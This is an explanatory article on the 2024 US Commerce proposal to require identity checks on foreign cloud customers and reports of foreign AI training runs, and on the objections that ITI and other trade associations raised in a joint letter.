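# ITI's 2024 comments on the US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers and report AI training

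## What would the 2024 proposal have required of cloud companies?

On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required these companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's business with them could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The public had until 29 April to comment. That day the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, joined ten other associations in a letter opposing the design of both requirements. Another signer, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), published it as the *IaaS Multi Association Letter*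 (2024).

The "IaaS" in that title stands for infrastructure as a service, which means renting basic computing resources, such as servers, storage and networks, to run software of the customer's choice. A customer can often have a server running within minutes of signing up and drop it just as quickly, which suits attackers. BIS described foreign hackers who rent American servers to steal trade secrets, spy, or target critical infrastructure, then move to new servers before investigators catch up. Foreign resellers, which are non-US companies that sell a US provider's cloud infrastructure to their own customers, make hackers harder to trace. Some resellers may keep no record of who their customers are, so an investigator who serves a valid legal demand on the American provider might learn only the reseller's name.

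### Two executive orders

The identity checks come from Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules that would require providers to verify the identities of foreign account holders and let Commerce restrict the accounts of particular foreigners or whole countries.

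The Department of Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021 it instead published a request for comments, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). Among other things, it asked whether providers could check only foreign customers or would in practice have to check everyone. It received 21 comments. According to BIS, the information companies collected at sign-up varied, though it normally included an email address and a means of payment. Most commenters expected new burdens, and some doubted that the checks would work because capable attackers know how to get around them.

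The AI part came much later and much faster. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI that Trump has since revoked. Section 4.2(c), as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to propose that cloud providers report foreign customers who train certain large models. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers. Biden told Congress, in a message printed as *House Document 118-75*, that these provisions answered the same national emergency over cyberattacks as the 2021 order. Both parts therefore rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. (The 2023 order also demanded reports from AI developers themselves, but under a different statute, and that demand was no part of this rule.)

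The proposal appeared on Monday 29 January 2024, one day after the 90-day period from Biden's signature ended. It combined the three-year-old scheme for identifying foreign cloud customers with the three-month-old scheme for reporting AI training.

### Checking who the customer is

In its 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, BIS compared the checks to existing "Know Your Customer" rules in other industries. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the lawyers Slack, Duffy and colleagues compared the checks to the financial industry's rules and warned that the checks could be burdensome.

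Any US person offering an IaaS product would have counted as a provider, including an American reseller with no servers of its own, but foreign subsidiaries of American companies would have been excluded. The product definition covered free trials, virtual servers and whole physical machines, and BIS interpreted it to also include content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. For the top figure, BIS assumed that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services, which it thought unlikely but had no data to rule out.

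Each provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a procedure for collecting customers' details and verifying the identity of foreign ones. The provider would first have to find out whether each prospective customer, and every "beneficial owner" of that customer, was a US person. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. If they were all US persons, the rule would stop applying to the account. The provider would have to use reasonable diligence to check any claim to be a US person, rather than take the customer's word for it.

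How much they would ask of Americans is less clear. In the preamble BIS described a minimum set of data for all prospective customers, while the rule text demands the full set only of foreign ones. The set consists of:

- name, address and the places from which the customer will use the service, plus, for a company, the country whose law governs it and its beneficial owners;
- means and source of payment, down to card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets;
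- email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

The 2021 order had also listed national identification numbers. BIS dropped them as unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

The provider must verify who the customer and the owners are before it opens the account. It may use documents, other methods, or both, and may fit the procedure to its own products and risks, as long as it ends up with a reasonable belief that it knows who they are. The CIP must also cover failed verification: when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted or closely watched use while checking continues, when to close the account, and how a legitimate customer who fails the check can get redress. Allowing use before checking is finished is in some tension with the requirement to verify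 first, and BIS asked for comments on whether to permit it at all.

The provider would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, and limit access to people with a need to know. BIS estimated that each new account would take about twenty minutes of staff time and that each firm would add 100 to 1,000 accounts a year. That range looks low for the four large companies that, as BIS noted, dominate the market.

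Providers would keep most of this customer data themselves, ready for law enforcement requests. They would send Commerce an initial certification and then one every year, describing how their CIP works. It would cover their verification tools, their methods for spotting malicious activity and large training runs, the number of customers, a list of all foreign resellers, and information on any foreign customers still unverified. A new provider would have to file before giving any foreign customer an account. Commerce could require a provider to hand over its written CIP within ten days, order it to fix shortcomings, and carry out compliance assessments when and how Commerce chose. BIS expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule.

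The heaviest duty involving third parties concerned foreign resellers. An American provider could have dealt only with resellers that had a customer identification program (CIP) meeting the same core standards, and would have had to collect and file their certifications each year. If evidence showed that a reseller had no working CIP or was making no good-faith effort against abuse, the provider would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. In effect, providers would have supervised foreign companies over which Commerce had no direct authority.

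### Special measures and penalties

Besides identity checks, which help investigators after the fact, the proposal included "special measures" that would have let the Secretary of Commerce bar or set conditions on accounts. These could have applied to a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of reselling them to people who do. They could also have applied to any foreign person located in a country with a significant number of such users or resellers. The Secretary would first have needed reasonable grounds and consultation with the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would also have had to weigh the competitive harm to American providers and the damage to legitimate business. A measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce published an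 extension.

The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. In the preamble, the Secretary's determination takes effect 30 days after publication. Under the rule text, the measure applies as soon as the Secretary issues it, but no provider has to act on it for 180 days. The 2021 order also contains a 180-day delay, but as a one-time grace period that starts with the final regulations. The proposal, probably through a drafting error, counts the 180 days from each determination, which would give a named hacking group half a year's notice.

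Violators would have faced penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Civil fines could have reached $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations would have carried criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Failing to maintain a customer identification program and failing to file a report would each have counted as a violation.

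### Reporting foreign AI training

Section 7.308 of the draft would have required a provider to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction that led, or might lead, to the training of a covered AI model, if a foreign person was making the deal or someone else was making it for them. "Knowledge", a term from export control law, includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable, and a company can have it even if it deliberately avoids learning the facts. "Training" means any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which is broad enough to include further training of an existing model.

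BIS gave four examples of reportable transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the credits will be used to train such a model. In a third, the training is not reportable at first but becomes so when adjustments during training, or new insights into what the model can do, give the American company reason to think that the model will qualify. In the last, an American company trains the model for a foreign client on equipment in someone else's building, and the company doing the training has to report.

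The proposal's definition of a covered AI model has two parts. The first describes a model that meets the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", or has other "technical parameters of concern", and could aid or automate malicious cyber activity such as finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering or spreading disinformation. The 2023 order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general AI model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that could pose serious security risks, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control.

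A provider renting out machines has little means of judging any of that in advance. Hence the second layer, under which a model counts if it meets technical conditions that Commerce would publish later, in interpretive rules, and update as the technology moved. The proposal contains no number. BIS wrote only that the conditions might include the amount of computing used in training. Until Commerce decided, the 2023 order supplied an interim test with two parts, both of which a model had to meet:

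- training that takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- a cluster of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its full theoretical speed, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters don't reach that speed, so the run would take longer.

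BIS's preamble mentions the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, but the rule text would also have required cloud companies to report the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the policies for protecting the trained model's weights (its parameters) from theft. They would also have had to report any security incidents in the past four years in which outsiders or insiders got unauthorized access to weights or source code. Much of this is information about the customer's business that a cloud company would not normally have.

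The provider would have had 15 calendar days to file a report after the transaction, or after learning of it. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to the American provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Corrections and answers to follow-up questions would also have been due within 15 days.

The customer would not have needed a license or other approval from Commerce before starting a training run, and section 7.308 would not have given Commerce the power to stop the run. After a compliance assessment, however, Commerce could have reviewed a transaction under its existing authority over the technology supply chain, which BIS describes as including the power to prohibit transactions outright.

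### The exemption

Section 7.306 would have let the Secretary exempt a provider from the CIP requirement if it showed that it ran an abuse deterrence program (ADP), a set of security practices against misuse of cloud services. An ADP focuses on how accounts behave, whereas a CIP establishes who the customer is. The provider would have had to list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or anomalous account activity, keep the list up to date, watch for those signs, and respond to them with measures ranging from contacting the customer to closing the account. A senior manager or the board would have had to approve the program.

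The Secretary of Commerce would have had discretion over whether to grant the exemption. The provider would apply in writing, and the Secretary would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding, with no deadline. Besides the provider's own security work, the Secretary would consider whether it voluntarily cooperated with law enforcement and whether it belonged to an industry consortium for sharing threat data in privacy-preserving ways. Exempt providers would report every year, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

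The exemption also did not cover AI training reports. An exempt provider would still have to give Commerce the name, owners, payment details and internet addresses of any foreign customer training a covered model. It would need a way to know which of its big customers were foreign, even if it did not have to check at sign-up.

### One customer from sign-up to training run

Vestmar, a hypothetical company, builds language software in Oslo. Its two founders own 40 and 35 percent, and an American investor owns the remaining 25 percent. Vestmar applies for an account with a large US provider that has no exemption.

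The provider establishes that Vestmar is a Norwegian entity and therefore a foreign customer. Each of the three owners holds at least 25 percent, so the provider must identify them all. It collects Vestmar's and the founders' details and checks them, perhaps against a company register and passports. It must also verify that the investor is American. If a founder's passport looks doubtful, the provider follows its CIP's procedures for failed checks and refuses or restricts the account. Otherwise, it opens the account and starts keeping the access records.

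For two years Vestmar rents modest capacity and trains small models. The provider files its annual certification and periodically rechecks its customer information, but it sends Commerce nothing that names Vestmar. When a Danish fund buys out the American investor, Vestmar has to tell the provider about any individual who becomes a beneficial owner as a result, and the provider verifies that person's identity too.

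Then, on 1 March, Vestmar signs a contract for a cluster above the interim capacity threshold, to train a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations. Because the provider knows the specifications, the transaction is covered as soon as the contract is signed, before training begins. By 16 March, the provider must file a report that identifies Vestmar, gives the size and dates of the run, lists the chips, and describes how Vestmar will protect the weights. The provider has to ask Vestmar for that last item. The run can go ahead in the meantime, and Commerce may ask follow-up questions.

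If Vestmar had bought the same capacity through a reseller in Frankfurt, the reseller would have done the identity checks under its own CIP and reported the contract to the American provider by 16 March. The provider would then have had until 31 March to pass the report to Commerce. If the reseller failed to report and did not correct this after a warning, the provider would have had to suspend its service to the reseller, which would also have cut off every other customer the reseller served from those machines.

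## Why did ITI oppose the customer identity checks?

ITI lobbies for technology companies. In August 2021 it said it had 80 member companies (ITI, 2021), and that October it listed their sectors, including hardware, software, semiconductors, network equipment, cybersecurity and internet services (ITI, 2021). No separate ITI comment on the cloud rule has turned up from 2021 or 2024, so this section takes ITI's arguments from the joint letter it signed with ten other organizations: the Alliance for Digital Innovation, CCIA, the Cyber Threat Alliance, the Cybersecurity Coalition, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association, the National Foreign Trade Council, the Representative of German Industry and Trade, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

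A letter with eleven signers is usually a compromise, so ITI may have wanted more or less than the signers requested. Several of the other signers also filed separate comments, which represent only their own positions. ITI is separate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with a similar name. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF accepted the aim of the rule but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective.

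The associations referred to their members' own IaaS products, so some of those members would have had to run the checks. Any cloud provider in ITI would have had to pay for staff, make sure its foreign resellers complied, certify its program to Commerce every year and risk penalties for mistakes. It would also have had to ask foreign customers for details that a competitor abroad might not need. The objections may still be right, but the members' interest in the outcome is a good reason to compare them with other evidence.

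### Would attackers give their real names?

The associations objected mainly that the Customer Identification Program (CIP) would not stop attackers. They argued that people who rent servers for attacks are unlikely to give genuine details, and that being asked for them won't deter these people.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reached much the same view. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), it predicted that attackers would sign up through American front men, or invent American customers and use a US internet address to make them convincing. It thought the checks would be "a mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers. IST was not entirely independent of the letter's signers, since it was studying the alternative to the CIP with one of them, the Cyber Threat Alliance.

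In both scenarios from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), attackers exploit the exception for Americans, so they would lie about their nationality, and a provider's diligence might not catch the lie. An attacker can also skip sign-up by buying a stolen login to an account whose real owner may have passed every check. IST's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud logins, many of them for dormant accounts.

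The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a partial answer, because it wanted the records to help investigators as well as to deter misuse. Some records would help even if a customer gave a false name, since the same payment card or internet address may appear on several accounts. BIS chose the two-year retention period so that law enforcement could still get the records if an account later came under suspicion.

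The associations did not mention this use and judged the CIP only by whether it would deter attackers, the test it is most likely to fail. Their argument is also weaker for ordinary criminals than for foreign intelligence services, because a small-time fraudster would at least have to pay for a convincing false identity.

### What did the advisory committee find?

The associations cited the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives, as outside support. The White House had asked NSTAC in December 2022 to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. The draft report was on the agenda for a vote in September 2023 (NSTAC, 2023), and the committee approved it unanimously, according to *White House Advisory Committee Recommends Ways to Combat Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (Edwards, 2024).

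The associations reported the main conclusion correctly. In the working draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the committee found that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. It gave several reasons:

- Companies can't quickly and accurately tell foreign users from domestic ones, and extra requirements for foreigners would give attackers more reason to pose as Americans.
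- Attackers can do so with hijacked US internet addresses, virtual private networks, and American phone numbers and street addresses.
- They might also move to uncooperative providers abroad, where American investigators have less reach.
- Demand for convincing identities would enlarge the market for identity fraud.

The claim that identity checks were "unlikely to decrease abuse" was a judgment based mostly on testimony from well-informed people, and nobody had measured the effect. NSTAC acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the tradeoffs in trying to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones, which made it hard to estimate the value of possible solutions. The people who briefed it disagreed. Some government officials thought identity checks would make the cloud market more transparent and help them monitor threats. Another official had no data on whether such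 a requirement would be useful. Company representatives said the checks were unproven as a way to prevent abuse or to trace attackers afterwards.

Those people also had a stake in the outcome. Amazon's Stephen Schmidt co-chaired the subcommittee that did the study, alongside Hock Tan of the chip and software company Broadcom. Four people from Amazon Web Services took part, as did two from Google and one each from Microsoft, Oracle and Cloudflare. Of the 35 leaders and members listed in the draft, only two worked for the government. John Miller of ITI was also a member. *Written Testimony of John S. Miller* (Miller, 2021), submitted to Congress, gives his title as ITI's senior vice president of policy and general counsel. ITI's letter doesn't mention that its own senior lawyer took part in the study it cites. The White House had also asked for ideas that kept to a voluntary model led by the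 private sector, so a mandatory identity check was unlikely to win support.

The associations overstated the NSTAC report in two places. First, NSTAC's finding concerned the scheme in the 2021 executive order, which included national identification numbers that BIS later dropped. The version the associations opposed was therefore less demanding than the one NSTAC had judged, although most of NSTAC's reasoning applies to both. Second, the associations wrote that NSTAC had recommended an "Abuse Deterrence Program". The working draft contains no program of that name. It recommends that government and industry write a framework of best practices together, which *could* become the basis for exempting providers from identity checks. The published report may differ a little, since the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NSTAC report details abuse of domestic infrastructure findings and recommendations*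 counts ten findings and the draft has eleven.

The same draft recommendation makes a point about timing that would have supported the associations' case better. NSTAC wanted the framework finished and assessed before Commerce issued any rules on collecting customer data. BIS published its proposal four months after the September meeting and asked commenters to suggest best practices.

### Privacy and foreign customers

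The associations also objected that American providers would have to collect and keep personal information about foreigners, and that customers might suspect the purpose was to pass it to the police. They worried most about the European Union. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries whose data protection the European Commission has not declared adequate. The EU's highest court struck down an earlier arrangement with the United States because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards. The Commission approved a replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023, after the United States tightened its intelligence rules.

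The associations feared that the CIP would reopen this dispute. Some of the people who briefed NSTAC went further, warning that Europeans might see the checks as a new American surveillance program aimed at them and doubt the US government's good faith. BIS replied in its proposal that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with international obligations, either because the law does not protect the data in question or because an exemption covers its collection. It didn't specify which data or which exemption.

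Still, the associations claimed only that the CIP could "heighten tensions", not that it would break EU law. The court had objected to intelligence agencies' access to data, whereas most CIP records would have stayed with the providers until investigators made a lawful request. In October 2021, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had similarly warned that the original order would disrupt data negotiations with the EU (Voci, 2021). The negotiations succeeded anyway, but that is only weak evidence against the warning because the Commerce Department had not yet proposed any checks for Europeans to object to.

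Privacy also matters for customers outside Europe. One person told NSTAC that users under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their own security police would get the records. In *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy, also raised concerns about collecting and disclosing user information.

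The associations also argued that foreign customers who disliked the checks might leave American providers, but they gave no figures or examples. NSTAC had one example, a company that lost significant business in a country with such checks because customers did not want to give the extra information. The committee also heard concern that Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei would benefit most, especially in emerging markets where few customers worry about Chinese data collection. This is plausible, but nobody estimated how many customers would leave. The signatures of a Japanese and a German business association suggest that American sellers were not the only ones uneasy about the checks.

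BIS's comparison with "Know Your Customer" rules in other industries is weakest here. Banks still have foreign customers, although, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted, they have had customer identification programs for many years. But international banks face similar rules in other countries, so a customer gains little by switching. When NSTAC did its study, no comparable system existed for internet companies outside the United States. Opening a cloud account is also much faster than opening a bank account, and speed is part of what cloud companies sell. Even some financial industry representatives told NSTAC that their version of the checks was of limited use.

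### How heavy was the burden?

The letter contains no cost estimate, but BIS produced one. It multiplied the estimated staff hours for each task by wages, which it doubled to cover benefits and overhead. The table gives BIS's rounded annual figures, with one-time costs spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,000 | $397,000 |
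| Developing a CIP | $25,000 | $2.3 million |
| Running the checks | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | $97,000 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certifications | $35,000 | $6.6 million |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,000 | $2.9 million |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $26,000 | $15.2 million |
| **Total** | **$277,000** | **$171.7 million** |

The high total is about 600 times the low one, mainly because BIS did not know whether the rule would cover 25 firms or 1,837. Per firm, the estimate is about $11,000 to $93,000 a year. Either sum is trivial for a company the size of Amazon, but $93,000 could hurt a small reseller. In their own comments, two of the letter's signers raised this concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for an assessment of the costs to small businesses, and SIIA warned of higher costs for small and medium-sized ones. BIS refused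 to exempt small firms because attackers could use them instead, though it would have let American resellers adopt their supplier's CIP.

BIS's cost estimate is probably too low for the largest providers because it assumes at most 1,000 new accounts per firm. BIS allowed $39 of a manager's time for each account, so a provider with a million new foreign accounts would spend $39 million, although at that scale it would surely automate the work. The estimate also leaves out software, fees to identity-checking services, the foreign resellers' own costs and any lost sales. BIS lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits, and the associations gave no figures either, so there was no good way to tell whether the checks were worth their cost.

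The number of checks also depends on how providers would deal with Americans. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argued in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that providers would have to collect details from every potential customer. ITI and the other signers did not make this argument in their letter, though it would have helped their case. A provider can't know who is foreign without asking, and it can't rely on the answer because a foreign attacker will claim to be American.

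BIS answered in the preamble that providers would collect details from everyone but verify only foreigners. That would save a lot of work, but one clause of the draft rule releases an account once the provider "verifies" that the customer and all the owners are US persons, using the same procedures as for foreigners. Another clause requires only a determination based on reasonable diligence. A cautious provider facing penalties would probably have followed the stricter clause and checked everyone. However, BIS reported that commenters in 2021 generally supported verifying all prospective customers.

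### The alternative

The associations wanted Commerce to put more weight on the abuse deterrence program (ADP), the set of security practices that could exempt a provider from the CIP. They wrote that in many cases their members already followed such practices: requirements for creating an account, analysis of risky behavior, built-in protections, processes to detect and stop suspicious activity, and fast incident response. Account requirements are themselves a kind of check at sign-up, so the associations and Commerce were closer than they appear in the letter.

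An ADP has the clear advantage of looking for abuse whoever the customer claims to be, so it can catch an American criminal, a foreigner posing as an American or a thief with a stolen login. But if the associations' members already did all this, the exemption would have added little security at those companies, and the gain would have come from other providers. NSTAC found that only some providers used the best practices, and that small and mid-size ones sometimes lacked basic tools because of cost or because nobody had agreed on which tools work. An ADP also doesn't give investigators a verified name. In 2021, some commenters had urged BIS to allow no exemptions, arguing that they would defeat the purpose of the order.

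The associations asked Commerce to strengthen the exemption, but their only specific suggestion was that it work with industry on more best practices. The Institute for Security and Technology was more precise about what the draft lacked:

- **Time.** A good ADP could take a long time to build, especially if several companies formed a consortium. IST wanted the one-year deadline for the CIP suspended while a provider made a good-faith attempt.
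- **A standard.** BIS had not set out the minimum elements by which it would judge an application. A provider unsure of approval might just set up a CIP, even if it thought an ADP would do more good.
- **Protection against revocation.** A provider that lost its exemption would suddenly be breaking the rule, because it had no CIP. IST asked for due process, including a reasonable chance to fix the problem first.

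The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) thought a consortium might eventually attract providers from allied countries, and it returned to the idea in *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (2025). In its 2024 comments, IST also recommended that BIS reverse the presumption and make the ADP the normal route. But it recognized that BIS was not free to redesign the scheme, because the 2021 order required Commerce to propose identity checks and only allowed it to grant exemptions.

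## Why did ITI want the AI training reports handled separately?

In the joint letter that CCIA published, the associations asked Commerce to move the AI training reports into a separate rule, clarify how they fit with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, and consider limiting them to "countries of concern". They also wrote that the reporting requirement was unworkable as drafted, because cloud companies don't readily know how their customers train AI or secure their systems. They saw possible benefits in a narrower version.

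ITI filed its own comment in October 2021, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) quotes on how providers look for misuse. That comment came two years before the order on AI reports, so the detail behind the letter's paragraph comes from other groups, including some that signed the letter.

### The case for two rules

SIIA (2024), one of the signers, argued that the AI part was far less developed than the identity checks, which government and industry had discussed for years. BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, did not sign the letter, but BSA (2024) also wanted two rules because the two parts had different aims. Identity checks are meant to catch people who misuse the cloud. A foreign company that trains a large model is usually doing nothing wrong, and the government only wants to know about it.

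The best reason to split the rule was probably that it didn't yet set the technical conditions for a covered model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to publish them later as "interpretive rules". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, an agency can issue interpretive rules without asking for public comment, but not rules that create new obligations. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the conditions would create obligations because they would determine who had to report. BIS strengthened that argument by describing its future determination as binding.

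Without a numerical threshold, the definition was very broad. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote that any model able to write computer code could count as potentially useful for cyberattacks, which would include most of the latest language models. SIIA worried that the rule would also cover fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and asked BIS to exclude it. A high threshold would have removed most of these cases, but in April 2024 nobody outside the government knew whether BIS would choose one. In a separate proposal, BIS could have named a figure and let people respond to it. The 2023 order's 90-day deadline did not prevent this, because it applied only to making a proposal, which BIS had already done.

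Splitting the rule also had a drawback. The AI reports needed something like the Customer Identification Program (CIP), because a provider can't report its foreign customers unless it knows which ones are foreign. The CIP could have gone ahead without the AI reports, but the associations wanted Commerce to put less weight on the CIP too. If Commerce had agreed to everything in the letter, it might have had neither verified customer names nor AI reports for some time.

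### Would a report break the Stored Communications Act?

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act as part of a larger law on electronic privacy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). Section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces in full, forbids a company that provides a "remote computing service" to the public from knowingly giving a customer's records to any government body. It protects all customers, whether American or foreign.

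Salgado and Litt (2024) concluded in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the Act appeared to prohibit the reports BIS wanted. They pointed out that the Act defines remote computing as offering the public computer storage or processing, which closely matches the proposal's definition of IaaS. Richard Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence.

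The Act has exceptions. A provider can hand over customer records:

- in response to a subpoena, court order or warrant;
- with the customer's consent;
- when it has to do so to provide the service, or to protect its own rights or property;
- in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury;
- in certain reports about child exploitation;
- to a foreign government under a special agreement;
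- to anyone who is not part of a government.

Under the last exception, a reseller could send its report to the American provider. But it would be a problem for the provider to pass the report on to Commerce, because no exception covers routine reports to a regulator.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, and BSA identified the legal process that the Act requires for the contents of an AI training report.

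| Information in the report | What the government would normally need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number, means of payment | A subpoena |
| Internet addresses and times of access | A subpoena according to BSA, possibly a court order according to the Center for Democracy & Technology |
| Size and dates of the training run, training and security practices | A court order, or a warrant if the details reveal the content of communications, according to BSA |

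The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that the government could still use these tools in an investigation. But an investigator has to know which customer to ask about, and Commerce was supposed to learn that from the reports.

BIS based the duty on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the conflict is between two statutes. Salgado and Litt argued that the privacy law should prevail because it is newer and more specific. The emergency powers law is general and dates from the 1970s, and Congress could have given the later law an exception for presidentially declared emergencies but didn't. They acknowledged that Commerce might have an answer, though the proposal did not mention the problem. The associations were milder, asking Commerce to clarify "if and how" the rule interacted with the privacy law. The Global Network Initiative wrote that the two directly conflict.

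Customer consent looks like the most promising way for a provider to comply with both laws. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote that the consent exception does not apply, but gave no reason. A provider could require customers to agree to the reports in their contracts. The proposal didn't tell providers to do this, and SIIA expected providers to have to renegotiate existing contracts anyway to obtain the information. If a customer refused, the provider would have to turn it away or break one of the two laws. A court might also ask whether consent is voluntary when the customer can't get the service without it.

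The rule as drafted therefore probably conflicted with the Act, but Commerce could probably have fixed it. As the Center for Democracy & Technology acknowledged, the CIP's record-keeping does not conflict with the Act, because the provider keeps those records.

### What can a cloud company see?

The associations claimed that providers don't readily have information about a customer's "AI training practices or cybersecurity practices". SIIA said that a provider normally sees only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of equipment. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that providers have no way of knowing when customers are training any AI model.

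A rough calculation helps to test these claims. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is 40 percent of a theoretical peak of 10^15. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the size in the 2023 order's interim test, the customer needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That is roughly 290 days on 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million. Any provider would notice an order that large, because it has to set the chips aside, connect them and charge for them. Its billing records therefore show the customer, the type and number of chips, and the hours. From these, the provider can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed.

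The records don't show what the operations were for. The customer may have trained one model with 10^26 operations, or ten models with 10^25 each, none of which would meet the interim test. It may also have used the chips to run a finished chatbot for the public or to simulate the weather. Even if the provider knows the customer trained a single large model, it can't tell from the bill whether the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities or at predicting protein shapes.

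BSA wrote that many contracts forbid the provider from inspecting the customer's work except in narrow circumstances. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, argued in its *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that customers would not store sensitive data with a provider that could look at it.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's claim is too strong for very large jobs, though much more convincing for small ones. A customer spending over $100 million will usually discuss its needs with the provider before signing, and the provider will often learn that the customer plans to train a model. The provider would not need to be certain, because the proposal's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability.

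The associations' narrower claim holds up well. Vestmar, the hypothetical Norwegian company, planned a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which would take about 208 million chip-hours, or 87 days on 100,000 chips. Its provider could calculate that from the contract. But only Vestmar could say how it protects the model's weights and whether anyone had gained unauthorized access to them in the past four years, and the provider could do little to check its answers.

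SIIA also objected to the words "could result" in the reporting duty, since almost any purchase of computing could eventually result in a customer training a large model. It wanted the duty to cover only use that actually results in such training. Providers would avoid many pointless inquiries, but Commerce would lose its advance warning because a signed contract would no longer be enough to require a report.

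The interim test also requires a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 of these chips has a capacity of only 10^19, so a customer willing to wait 290 days could complete the full 10^26 operations without meeting the test. Feldgoise and Dohmen wrote that a developer could also get around a threshold by spreading the work over several data centers or providers, so that no single provider sees enough computing to report.

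### What others proposed

BSA recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations and said foreign customers should report to the US government themselves. The provider would only check that the customer had reported. This avoids most of the legal problem, because the Stored Communications Act restricts providers but not their customers. The customer also has the information the report requires. BSA admitted that the threshold would catch some harmless large jobs and miss powerful smaller models.

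BIS took a similar approach to American developers in a separate September 2024 proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Developers would have filed quarterly notices about training runs above 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*. Commerce would have had less power over foreign developers. If one lied or stayed silent, the practical remedy would have been for its American provider to cut off its service.

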